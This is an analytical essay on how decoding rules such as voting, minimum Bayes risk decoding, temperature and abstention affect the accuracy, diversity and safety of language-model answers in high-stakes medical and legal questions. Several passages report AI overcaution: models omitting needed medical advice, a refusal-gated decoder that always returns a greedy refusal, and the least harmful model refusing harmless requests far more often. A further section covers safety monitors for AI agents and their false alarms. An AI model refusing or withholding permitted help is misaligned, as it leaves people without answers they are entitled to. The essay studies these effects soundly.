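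Weighting the votes of ten samples raised accuracy by only about 1% over plain voting on the same ten. The saving in samples was much larger, at 46%, because accuracy improves so slowly at that point that plain voting needed 18.6 samples on average to match ten weighted ones. The small accuracy gain makes these results easier to reconcile with Althoubi's, which showed no significant gain from weighted voting. Weighting probably helps a little on some models, mainly by saving computation.

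### Correcting the shares before choosing

Calibration matters most when some errors are worse than others, because the decision rule then depends on the exact share of samples that disagree. In the earlier example, where wrongly answering "safe" is ten times as bad as wrongly answering "unsafe", the threshold for answering "unsafe" is about 9% of the samples. This threshold assumes that the share of samples giving an answer is the probability that the answer is right.

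*Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting the share of samples that give each answer before choosing one. The operator takes questions with known answers, groups those on which the model's samples split in the same way, and finds how often each answer was right. Minimum Bayes risk decoding then uses those frequencies instead of the raw shares. For example, when 5% of samples are "unsafe", the uncorrected rule outputs "safe", but the corrected rule outputs "unsafe" if 15% of past questions with that split turned out to be unsafe.

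They show that, with a perfect correction, no other rule that uses only the model's distribution of answers has a lower expected loss. In their experiments, an approximate correction consistently improved results, but the size of the gain was mostly unrelated to ECE. One likely reason is that a correction helps only when it changes the decision. Lowering a confidence from 99% to 80% improves ECE a lot, but if both errors are equally harmful, the answer stays the same.

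The guarantee holds on average, but the rule can give strange results for individual questions. Suppose that when every sampled answer is "safe", the combination is unsafe 12% of the time. If a missed unsafe combination counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1.2 for answering "safe" and 0.88 for answering "unsafe". Because the rule can't tell these unanimous questions apart, it would answer "unsafe" to all of them and raise a false alarm on 88%. Lowering the sampling temperature makes this worse because more questions get unanimous answers, and the operator would also have to refit the correction.

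### Doubt that disappears in the selection

Even when the samples contain a useful warning, the user may never see it. Voting and minimum Bayes risk decoding usually return the text of one sample, with only as much doubt as that sample expressed. Suppose that of 20 answers about a drug combination, nine say without a caveat that it is safe, six say that it is probably safe but to check with a pharmacist, and five say it isn't safe. A user who got one random sample would see a caveat or a warning 55% of the time. A system that groups the answers by conclusion would find 15 for "safe" and return one of them. If it picked that one at random, the user would see a caveat only 40% of the time, and would never learn that a quarter of the samples said the combination wasn't safe.

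The simplest remedy is to tell the user how the samples split, though a percentage leaves out the content of the other answers. *SelfReflect* (2025) criticizes most research on uncertainty for attaching one number to one answer in this way. It proposes a way to measure how well a written summary conveys the full range of a model's answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead trains models to hedge a single answer in line with their own uncertainty. A user would then see some of that uncertainty without the system drawing 20 samples each time. But these hedges reflect only the model's own uncertainty, so they give little warning of a systematic error.

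## What do users lose when answers become less varied?

Users of a more repeatable system can miss a useful answer that appears in only a few samples. They can also lose the warning they would get from a second answer that contradicts the first, and the safeguard that other people with the same question may get a different answer. These losses matter little for a question such as the maximum daily dose of a drug, but more for a choice between treatments on which doctors disagree. The decoding rule is only partly responsible, because many trained models give much the same answer every time, even at a temperature of 1.

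### Counting different answers

The simplest measures of diversity compare wording. For example, distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers by the total number of such sequences. It doesn't distinguish paraphrases from new ideas, so two paraphrases of the same warning score as more varied than "it is safe" and "it is not safe". Measures based on embeddings capture meaning better. They average the similarity between every pair of answers, and a lower average indicates more variety.

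Another approach sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, called semantic clusters. The effective number of clusters allows for their unequal sizes:

effective number = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of answers in cluster k. Two equal clusters give 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.4.

Viewpoint coverage is the share of defensible positions on a question that the output includes. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a system can appear to do better just by generating more positions, including unsupported ones, so an evaluator also has to check that the positions are valid. If every answer sets out all the defensible positions, coverage can be complete without any variation between runs.

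In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) compared several measures of how much answers differ with human judgment. Eleven people labelled each of 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as meaningfully different or not. The rank correlation with the majority label was 0.63 for measures based on vocabulary and 0.78 for those based on embeddings. It was 0.90 to 0.94 for language models given instructions on which differences matter for each type of task.

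Suppose 60% of a model's answers about a patient's back pain recommend exercise, 30% recommend a painkiller, and 10% recommend an urgent scan to rule out a rare cause. If a single token decides among the three, changing the decoding rule has this effect:

| Rule | Exercise | Painkiller | Scan | Effective number | Average coverage in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 | 87% |
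| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.8 | 69% |
| Vote over many samples | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 33% |

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also usually favors the most typical answer. A system that runs a new vote for each user may still explain the exercises in different words each time, so a word count would show plenty of variety even though two of the three recommendations have disappeared.

Temperature also seems to affect wording more reliably than ideas. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which generated English and Czech texts, vocabulary was at least as varied at temperature 1 as at 0 in every case but one. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) counted the categories in sets of 990 ideas. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the count from 22 to 23, while people's ideas covered 28. At temperature 2, the text was often too garbled to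 categorize. But *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that higher temperatures added diversity, and that having a model think in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 added about as much as raising the temperature to 2 in English.

### An answer that one sample in ten gives

In the back-pain example, one user in ten would hear about the scan at temperature 1, and almost nobody would after a vote over many samples. That is a serious loss if the rare cause is dangerous. But ordinary sampling is a poor way to deliver a rare warning, because nine users in ten never see it and the one who does may not see the more common advice.

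The problem is probably greatest in diagnosis. *RareCollab* (2026) tested how well models identify the gene behind a rare inherited disease. Working from patients' symptoms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the right gene first in 33% of cases and among its top ten in 79%. In the other 46% of cases, a system that showed only the top suggestion would have left out the right gene even though the model had listed it in its top ten. These suggestions came from a ranked list rather than a set of samples, but returning only one answer discards the rest either way.

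An operator can instead return more than one answer. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) describes two ways to choose them. One selects a set of texts based on their expected utility plus a reward for variety. The other groups the samples into clusters and returns the central text of each, which in the example could show the user both the scan and the exercises. Both methods achieved better trade-offs between quality and variety than ordinary sampling.

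Prompting may be an easier way to get varied answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model to write several different answers in one response and give a probability for each. The probabilities may not be necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. In the NOHARM study of medical advice, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found that prompts encouraging completeness improved general-purpose models but made specialized clinical tools worse.

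### When a second answer disagrees

People sometimes check an answer by asking again. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time under ordinary sampling. A user who first gets the wrong answer will then get the right one on the second try 40% of the time. That chance falls to 21% if each answer is the majority vote of fifteen samples, and to zero if the system repeats a stored answer.

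*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that people notice such contradictions. Participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual questions, and the researchers identified inconsistencies as one of three features likely to influence how much people rely on a model. One participant trusted ChatGPT less because it answered simple questions inconsistently.

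The warning also reaches users whose first answer was right. On the same question, they have a 60% chance of getting the wrong answer if they ask again, and might believe it. A contradiction protects people only if it leads them to check a better source, such as a pharmacist.

### A thousand people with the same question

If 1,000 people ask the same question and each gets a fresh answer with a 5% chance of being wrong, about 50 will get a wrong answer, usually between 36 and 64. If the operator draws one answer and serves it to everybody, the average is still 50, but either all 1,000 people get a wrong answer or none do.

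Greedy decoding and voting also give everyone the same answer, but their effect depends on what the 5% means.

| Source of the 5% | Fresh sample for each user | One stored sample | Vote over many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer has a 5% chance of being wrong | About 50 wrong | 0 or 1,000 wrong | 0 wrong |
| The model is always wrong on one question in 20 | 0 or 1,000 wrong | 0 or 1,000 wrong | 0 or 1,000 wrong |

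In the second row, the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so sampling doesn't make users' errors independent. Voting spreads an error only when the wrong answer is the most common one but not the only one, as with the earlier questions, where voting increased the number of wrong answers from 600 to 1,000.

The concern about shared errors predates chatbots. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for each of them alone. Their result concerns linked decisions, such as those of firms competing for the same job applicants, so it doesn't apply directly to patients who each want a correct dose.

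Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, moved the focus to the people affected. They introduced the term outcome homogenization for cases in which the same person gets a bad outcome from every system, and measured it as

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

If a patient consults three services that each have an independent 5% chance of error, all three will be wrong 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000. If the three serve the same stored answer, they will all be wrong 5% of the time, which is 400 times as often, so H is 400. In experiments with older prediction systems, sharing training data reliably increased H. Building on the same large model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model.

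Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave better medical advice than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work. They infer that different companies' models make partly different mistakes.

People who compare answers can catch an error more easily when only some of them received it. If ten members of a patients' group ask a question that the model gets wrong 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer, but the correct answers will usually outnumber the wrong ones. If all ten get the same wrong answer from a stored response, comparing answers will make them more confident in it.

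A uniform error is easier for an operator to find and fix. A tester who asks the right question and knows the answer will see it in one test, but would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs 5% of the time. If the operator corrects a wrong stored answer after 200 of the 1,000 people have seen it, the average number of people misled falls from 50 to 10. The correction comes too late if nobody notices the error until everyone has been harmed, as when tenants learn that an appeal deadline was wrong after they have all missed it.

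Google had to correct a widely shown error of this kind in January 2026. According to The Independent, the Guardian had found that AI summaries above Google's search results gave the normal range for liver blood tests without properly allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that severely ill people could wrongly believe their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* identifies two searches for which Google then removed the summaries. The removal covered only specific phrases, according to Android Authority, so a differently worded search could still have produced the same mistake. The text may have varied somewhat between users, but the error was stable enough for journalists to find and Google to act on.

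### How alike are the answers already?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known evidence of sameness, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 means identical embeddings. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Min-p, a decoding rule meant to add variety, made little difference even at temperature 2, with 61% of pairs still above 0.8.

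*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the sameness. One metaphor may compare time to a river and another to a thief. Pairs like this, which express different ideas but share a subject, length and style, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction.

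Neither study compares the models' answers with people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time mentioned a river, but people have also compared time to a river since antiquity.

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. They asked 25 American physicians to choose, and asked 12 models ten times per case at temperature 1. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases. The models were no more likely to vary their recommendations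 on cases that divided the physicians than on other cases.

Lowering the temperature would therefore remove little variety from these recommendations. The choice of model matters more, because the models' priorities differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did. Four models, including GPT-5.2, gave patient autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The exact weights depend on how the researchers labelled the values at stake, and a second group of physicians often labelled them differently. But a hospital that adopts a single model will apply that model's priorities to all its patients, whichever decoding rule it uses.

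### What a higher temperature cannot restore

If a model gives one answer 99% of the time and a single token decides it, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves that answer at 91%. The same change flattens the probabilities of every other token, so the text becomes garbled before the ideas become much more varied.

Part of the sameness comes from chatbot training. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to typicality bias, meaning that the people who rate answers for this training tend to prefer familiar text, so the model learns to produce it. Mingyi Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions about popular misconceptions. All ten had the same meaning on 28.5% of the questions for the chatbot version of Qwen3-14B, but on only 1.0% for its base model. The rate was much lower for two other chatbots, at 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for one from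 Mistral. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found some models whose answers were more varied than the data they were supposed to match.

The preferences may already exist in the base model. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked base models to complete metaphors on five topics. The answers about time were varied until the researchers added a chatbot-like opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", before the prompt. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B then compared time to a river in 87% of its answers.

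Fortier and colleagues also trained this model on a small set of examples. Adding one metaphor that the model already tended to use made that metaphor much more common. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model picked up the comparison only after five to seven repetitions. This suggests that later training mostly amplifies existing tendencies, though enough examples can create new ones. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's recurring stories about "Elias" and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

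Changing the prompt can recover some variety that changing the temperature can't. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unusual metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

### When there is only one right answer

Some high-stakes questions have one right answer, such as the maximum dose for a particular patient or the last day on which a tenant can appeal. Users gain nothing from varied answers to these questions. Jain and colleagues treat sameness as desirable when a question has a single verifiable answer. The operator may still want to sample several answers internally, since disagreement among them can reveal uncertainty, but the user doesn't need to receive one at random.

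However, a question often leaves out a fact that determines the answer. A dose may depend on the patient's weight and kidney function, and a tenant's deadline may depend on where they live and when the notice arrived. The liver-test summaries failed in this way. If samples disagree because they assume different facts, a vote returns the answer based on the most common assumption without stating that assumption. A better system would prompt the user for the missing fact or give a separate answer for each case.

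Some choices have no answer that is right for everybody because they depend on what a person values. Examples are whether to accept a harsh treatment for a small chance of more time, or whether to settle a lawsuit that might be won at trial. Varying the answer at random is a poor remedy, because the variation has nothing to do with the person's wishes. The person needs an answer that covers both options. Chandak and colleagues found that models mostly provide this. The models' explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant values on average and gave equal weight to the two sides. But the models devoted more space to the option they recommended, and a recommendation that never changes could still push thousands of undecided patients the same way.

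### Refusals of harmless requests

A more conservative decoding rule could also make a model refuse more harmless requests, but there is little direct evidence on this. Larsen's experiment, for instance, used only harmful requests. In principle, the rule could increase or reduce refusals, depending on whether the model usually refuses or answers a given request.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a safeguard that can only add refusals to high-temperature sampling. The software first generates a greedy answer and returns it if it is a refusal. Otherwise it discards that answer and samples a new one at a high temperature. This keeps a high temperature from weakening the model's refusals. But if the greedy answer to a harmless question is a refusal, the user will always get that refusal, even if most high-temperature samples would have answered the question.

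Withholding advice can also do harm. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harmful advice and harmful omissions. Claude Opus and GPT-5.2, which the researchers had ranked in advance as the most safety-trained, scored 0.16 and 0.09 for harmful advice but 0.79 and 1.13 for omissions. Llama 4 Maverick had the worst omission score, 2.28, so safety training can't be the only cause. These scores compare models rather than decoding rules. To see how changing the rule affects omissions, an operator would have to send the same harmless medical and legal questions under both settings and count how many get a usable answer.

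## When would switching by stakes reduce harm, and can stakes be detected?

Switching decoding rules when the stakes are high reduces harm only if the new rule makes a harmful answer less likely on the questions that trigger the switch. Software can partly detect high stakes, but it misses many serious requests and flags many ordinary ones. Even a perfect detector would not show whether the model's usual answer is right.

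### When a switch pays

Suppose a harmful answer to a question costs s, measured in money or any other unit. The usual decoding rule has a harm rate of h₀ on that question, and the alternative has a harm rate of h₁. The alternative also costs c more in computing, delay or lost usefulness. The expected cost is sh₀ with the usual rule and sh₁ + c with the alternative, so switching pays when

s(h₀ − h₁) > c

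The stakes, s, multiply the difference between the harm rates, so raising them makes the difference matter more but doesn't change which rule is safer. The table applies this to the two kinds of question from the earlier example, with a vote of fifteen samples as the alternative and c set to 1. Voting cuts a harm rate of 2% to almost zero but raises one of 60% to 79%.

| Cost of a harmful answer | Net gain from voting, 2% question | Net gain from voting, 60% question |
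|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| 100 | +1.0 | −19.7 |
| 1,000 | +19.0 | −188 |

Voting is worthwhile on the 2% question once the loss from a harmful answer exceeds 50. On the 60% question it is never worthwhile, and the damage it does grows with the stakes. An operator who uses voting only on high-stakes questions therefore uses it where a systematic error does the most harm. If the flagged questions are a mix of these two kinds, voting raises the harm rate when more than about 10% of them are like the 60% question.

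The same rule applies to switching between models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) compares a cheap model that costs $0.0006 per request and has a quality of 0.949 with a strong one that costs $0.015 and has a quality of 0.950. If quality is the chance of a right answer, the strong model prevents one error per thousand requests for an extra $0.0144 per request, so it is worth using only if an error costs more than $14.40.

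Many medical errors cost far more than that, so even a tiny reduction in harm can justify a lot of computing, but it is hard to know whether the reduction is real. Wind and colleagues found a 0.3-point drop in high-risk errors with voting on closed-book radiology questions. Taken at face value, that drop would make voting worthwhile whenever such an error cost more than about 330 times as much as the extra samples. But if the drop was due to chance and the true difference is zero or negative, no value of s justifies the switch.

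Stakes can be more useful when they are built into the decoding rule itself. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, for example, can treat some errors as worse than others, so the stakes help determine which answer the system returns. Switching to voting only makes the system more likely to return the most common answer.

### Declining to answer

Abstention is a third option. Suppose a right answer brings a benefit b, a wrong one causes a loss L, and declining to answer brings neither. If the answer has a probability p of being right, its expected value is pb − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when

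p > L/(b + L)

If the loss from a wrong answer is as large as the benefit of a right one, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and at 99 times it is 99%. The system should therefore require more confidence when the stakes are higher, as careful people do.

Declining is rarely neutral, though. If declining has value d, the threshold becomes (L + d)/(b + L). This value may be positive for a patient who can walk down the corridor to a pharmacist, but it is negative for one who can't reach anybody. With b = 1 and L = 9, changing d from 0 to −5 lowers the threshold from 90% to 40%. Taking no action was often dangerous in the NOHARM cases, so a system that assumes d = 0 in medicine will abstain too often.

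Unlike voting, abstention can prevent harm from systematic errors, but only if p is a good estimate of the chance that an answer is right. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the science questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for answering is 80%. An operator who used agreement as p would release all the answers to those questions, and every 100 of them would do 52 units of good and 192 of harm. Any rule that abstains only when samples disagree, including the consensus threshold in Meta's HUMBR, has this weakness.

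### Telling a model what is at stake

An operator could also tell the model the stakes and let it decide whether to answer. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate science (GPQA). The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In the riskiest main setting, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8 and a refusal scored 0, so a model should have answered only when it was more than 89% likely to be right.

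The table shows average scores in that setting, where answering every question correctly would score 1.

| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Scoring explained, refusal allowed | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three separate steps | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |
| Refusing every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Explaining the scoring barely helped. A program that refused every question would have outscored the average model in all but one of these cases, where the two would have scored almost the same.

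The models could do the necessary arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the exam question with a pure gamble on four boxes, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time under a scoring rule where answering could only lose points. Under the same rule, they refused only 6% to 42% of the time on GPQA questions. Wu, Tam and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to combine answering, judging their confidence and weighing the payoffs.

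Giving each skill its own prompt helped considerably, as the third row shows. The model first answered the question, then rated its confidence in the answer, and finally decided whether to answer, given that rating and the scoring rule. Putting all three steps into one prompt brought no consistent gain.

Even with separate steps, the confidence ratings limited the results. When a wrong answer lost 8 points, GPT-4o scored −0.05 on GPQA, close to the 0 it would have got by refusing every question. When a wrong answer lost 4 points, it scored −1.12, not far from the −1.42 it got by answering every question. The confidence threshold for answering was 89% in the first case and 80% in the second, so many of its ratings probably lay between those values, although it was right on only 52% of the questions.

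The separate steps also had a drawback in low-risk settings, where even a random guess had a positive expected score. Models still refused some questions and scored slightly lower than when the prompt didn't mention the scoring. The researchers recommend removing the option to refuse in such settings, but an operator can do that only if it already knows the stakes are low.

These models are old, but two early reasoning models showed the same pattern. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, o3-mini's score rose from −1.69 to −0.52 with separate steps, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from −1.68 to −0.23. Both would still have scored higher by refusing every question. The study also gave the risk in points, whereas a real patient might only mention in passing that they take warfarin.

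### One model with adjustable caution

Another approach builds the adjustment into the model. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained individual models to vary their caution according to a number, α, that the user or operator sets with each request. Training rewards the model for the average quality of the worst fraction α of its answers to a prompt, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. At α = 1, this is the ordinary average.

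Suppose one way of answering gets a reward of 8 in 90% of cases and −10 in the other 10%, while another always gets 5. The first has the higher average, 6.2 compared with 5. With α = 0.1, only the worst 10% of outcomes count, so the second is better, with a score of 5 compared with −10.

A small extra network converts α into a mixture of adjustments to some of the model's weights. The researchers found that this method controlled caution more reliably than writing the risk level into the prompt. They also found that one adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level. They used models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

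This method changes the model's probabilities before any decoding rule applies, so it could in principle alter the model's usual answer as well as its rare ones. But the rewards come from another model trained on human preferences. If that model gives a high reward to a mistaken answer about two drugs, extra caution won't make the answer less likely. Liu and colleagues have a person choose α, so it remains unclear how a system would choose it.

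### Stakes, difficulty and alarming words

To choose decoding settings automatically, a system needs a way to detect stakes. Several properties that are easier to measure could be mistaken for stakes, such as difficulty (how likely the model is to be wrong) and uncertainty (how widely its samples or probabilities spread). Neither depends on the consequences of a mistake. A wrong answer to a very hard competition maths problem can be harmless, while the maximum daily dose of paracetamol is easy to state and dangerous to get wrong.

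In the switching rule, difficulty affects the harm rates and stakes are s. Research on adapting computation has mostly worked on the harm rates. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) notes that much of the work on dividing computation among questions ranks them by estimated difficulty. *Control the Temperature* (2025) uses greedy decoding at some tokens and sampling at others, depending on what it calls sampling risk:

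sampling risk = R(x) − E[R([x, v])]

Here R(x) is the accuracy of finishing the text x with greedy decoding, and the second term is the expected accuracy if the software first draws one random token v and then continues greedily. A high value means that sampling at that point is likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The value does not reflect how much harm an error would do, so it would be the same for a crossword clue and a prescription with the same chance of error.

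Average accuracy can also hide failures on a small group of high-stakes questions. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 99% of the time overall but fails on every question about a certain kind of medication interaction, which makes up the other 1%. A system with an overall accuracy target of 99% would send every question to the cheap model. They suggest setting a separate target for each group of requests, or always sending a protected group to the stronger model. Someone still has to decide which groups to protect, and the software has to detect which requests belong to them.

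Sensitive wording is the easiest sign to detect and probably the most misleading. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their detector classed a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but classed it as low-stakes when the word "emergency" was removed. Mild phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes caused the opposite error, making a serious situation look harmless.

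Some definitions also group misuse with decisions that have serious consequences. A classifier prompt in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) instructs the model to answer yes if a conversation could significantly affect health, legal status or finances, or if it relates to exploitation or security risks. A decoder given only that flag can't distinguish a question about how to poison someone, which should be refused, from a question about whether two medicines are safe together, which needs a correct answer.

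### How often are the stakes high?

High-stakes messages are uncommon in many services, so false alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 messages are high-stakes, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 160 of the 200 high-stakes messages and misses 40. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 ordinary messages, so only about a quarter of its 650 flags are correct.

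| Share of messages that are high-stakes | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 2% |
| 2% | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| 12% | 960 | 240 | 440 | 69% |

False alarms make switching harder to justify. If the new decoding rule adds a burden c to each of the 650 flagged messages but prevents significant harm only in the 160 high-stakes ones, switching has a net benefit when 160 × s(h₀ − h₁) exceeds 650c. A harmful answer therefore has to be about four times as bad to justify switching as it would with no false alarms. Drawing a few extra samples may still be worthwhile, but if the system declines to answer flagged messages, 490 people with ordinary questions get no help.

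A better detector increases harm if the new rule is worse on the flagged questions. Catching all 200 high-stakes messages instead of 160 would then increase the harm from switching by a quarter.

The 12% in the last row comes from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. A model rated each task on how hard its effects would be to reverse, who would see the result and how large the impact could be. Of the conversations it could assess, it rated 12% high-stakes and another 44% consequential, meaning that the task affected outsiders, was hard to undo or had a high internal cost. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% were rated high-stakes.

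Personal health and lifestyle guidance scored surprisingly low, averaging 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.14 for legal and financial guidance and 1.37 for software development. Many of those health conversations may have been about diet and exercise. The scale's definition probably lowers the average too, because it counts private tasks that affect only the user towards the lowest level, and a question about ibuprofen is usually private. An operator who adopted this scale could take more care with a press release than with a question about a drug interaction.

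The researchers also did little to check the ratings. They tested each rating prompt on ten conversations from another dataset and revised the prompts until the model matched all the human labels, up from 56% at first. Ten conversations are too few to establish an error rate, so the true share of high-stakes requests could be well above or below 12%. The share will also differ between a general chatbot and a hospital's own system.

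### What detectors catch

In the most direct study of detection, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognize situations in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. The probes read activations that Llama 3.3 70B had already computed for its answer, so they added almost no computation. The training examples came from GPT-4o, and the tests used other data, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots.

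The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases when the researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes cases. The best detector that used a full language model caught 55%. If 2% of 10,000 messages were high-stakes, these rates would give the following results.

| Detector | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 86 | 114 | 98 | 47% |
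| Best language model | 110 | 90 | 98 | 53% |

Both would miss nearly half of the high-stakes messages, or more. Ordinary traffic would probably be harder still, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases, which GPT-4o had rated between 4 and 7 out of 10, from the tests. They call high stakes a fuzzy, subjective idea, and the probe may have partly learned GPT-4o's interpretation of it.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend using a probe as a first filter and a stronger model to check the uncertain cases. The probe improved noticeably when they added as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, so a current model would probably do better as the second stage.

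Newer assistants still often overlook danger that the latest message doesn't mention. *Before You Continue* (November 2026) tested 13 of them on conversations in which a safety rule depended on how much time had passed. In one, a patient was due to have a tooth removed under sedation at 11:30 and had to stop drinking two hours before. At 10:05 the patient asked whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, even though the cutoff for drinking had passed at 9:30.

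On average, the assistants caught 30.5% of such violations. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9%, the next best model 47.8% and the old GPT-4o mini 0.1%. The false alarm rate averaged 1.95% on similar conversations where the action was allowed, though Opus 5 had the highest rate, at 7.0%. When a situation called for urgent action, the assistants addressed it in only 33.4% of their replies.

Poor arithmetic explains little of this. The assistants were right 92.4% of the time when asked directly how much time had passed, and stating the elapsed time in the prompt fixed fewer than half of the missed violations. The test didn't ask the models to classify stakes, and a separate classifier told to look for danger might do better. But a classifier that read only the question about gulps and sips would have no reason to flag it, because the question was dangerous only in combination with an earlier message.

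Monitors built to look for danger have the opposite problem, which is that they raise many false alarms. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from safety monitors that watch AI agents use tools. Depending on the monitor and the dataset, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were false. This share would be higher in ordinary use if unsafe actions are rarer there than in the test data, for the same reason as in the base-rate example.

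An operator couldn't fix this just by raising the threshold, because true and false alarms often had similar scores. Yan and colleagues instead trained a system to put the alarms most likely to be false first for human review. That can save reviewers time, but a chatbot has to choose its decoding rule before a person can review anything. These monitors judge whether an agent's actions are unsafe, not how much is at stake, so their error rates are only a rough guide to how well software can detect stakes.

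### Requests unlike the training data

A detector and the switch it controls can both look better in testing than they will in use. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows how this happens with routers, which read each request and choose which of several models should answer it. Some services, including ChatGPT, already route certain conversations this way. The study compares a router that tries to minimize harm with the simpler policy of using one model for every request.

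The result depends on how the researchers divide the data. In a random split, the test requests come from the same categories as the training requests, while in a held-out split they come from categories left out of training. The held-out split is more relevant to safety because an operator can't list every kind of dangerous request in advance.

Whether switching appears to reduce harm also depends on how evaluators choose the fixed model they compare it with. Some pick the model that did best on the test data, which no operator could do without knowing the results beforehand. The fair comparison uses the model that did best on the training data. The table gives average harm rates on HELM Safety, a set of safety tests, with whole categories held out.

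| Models to choose from | Fixed model chosen from training data | Router | Fixed model chosen with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 22.3% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 11.3% | 8.2% | 0% |

The router beat even the model chosen with hindsight when the splits were random, whatever the number of models, but it never did so on new categories. There it did somewhat better than the fair baseline on average, but the median difference was zero. This is mainly because, in 82% to 91% of the combinations of available models and held-out category, the router sent every request to the model the operator would have chosen anyway.

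Of the 44 fixed models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, a drawback that does not show up when only harm rates are compared.

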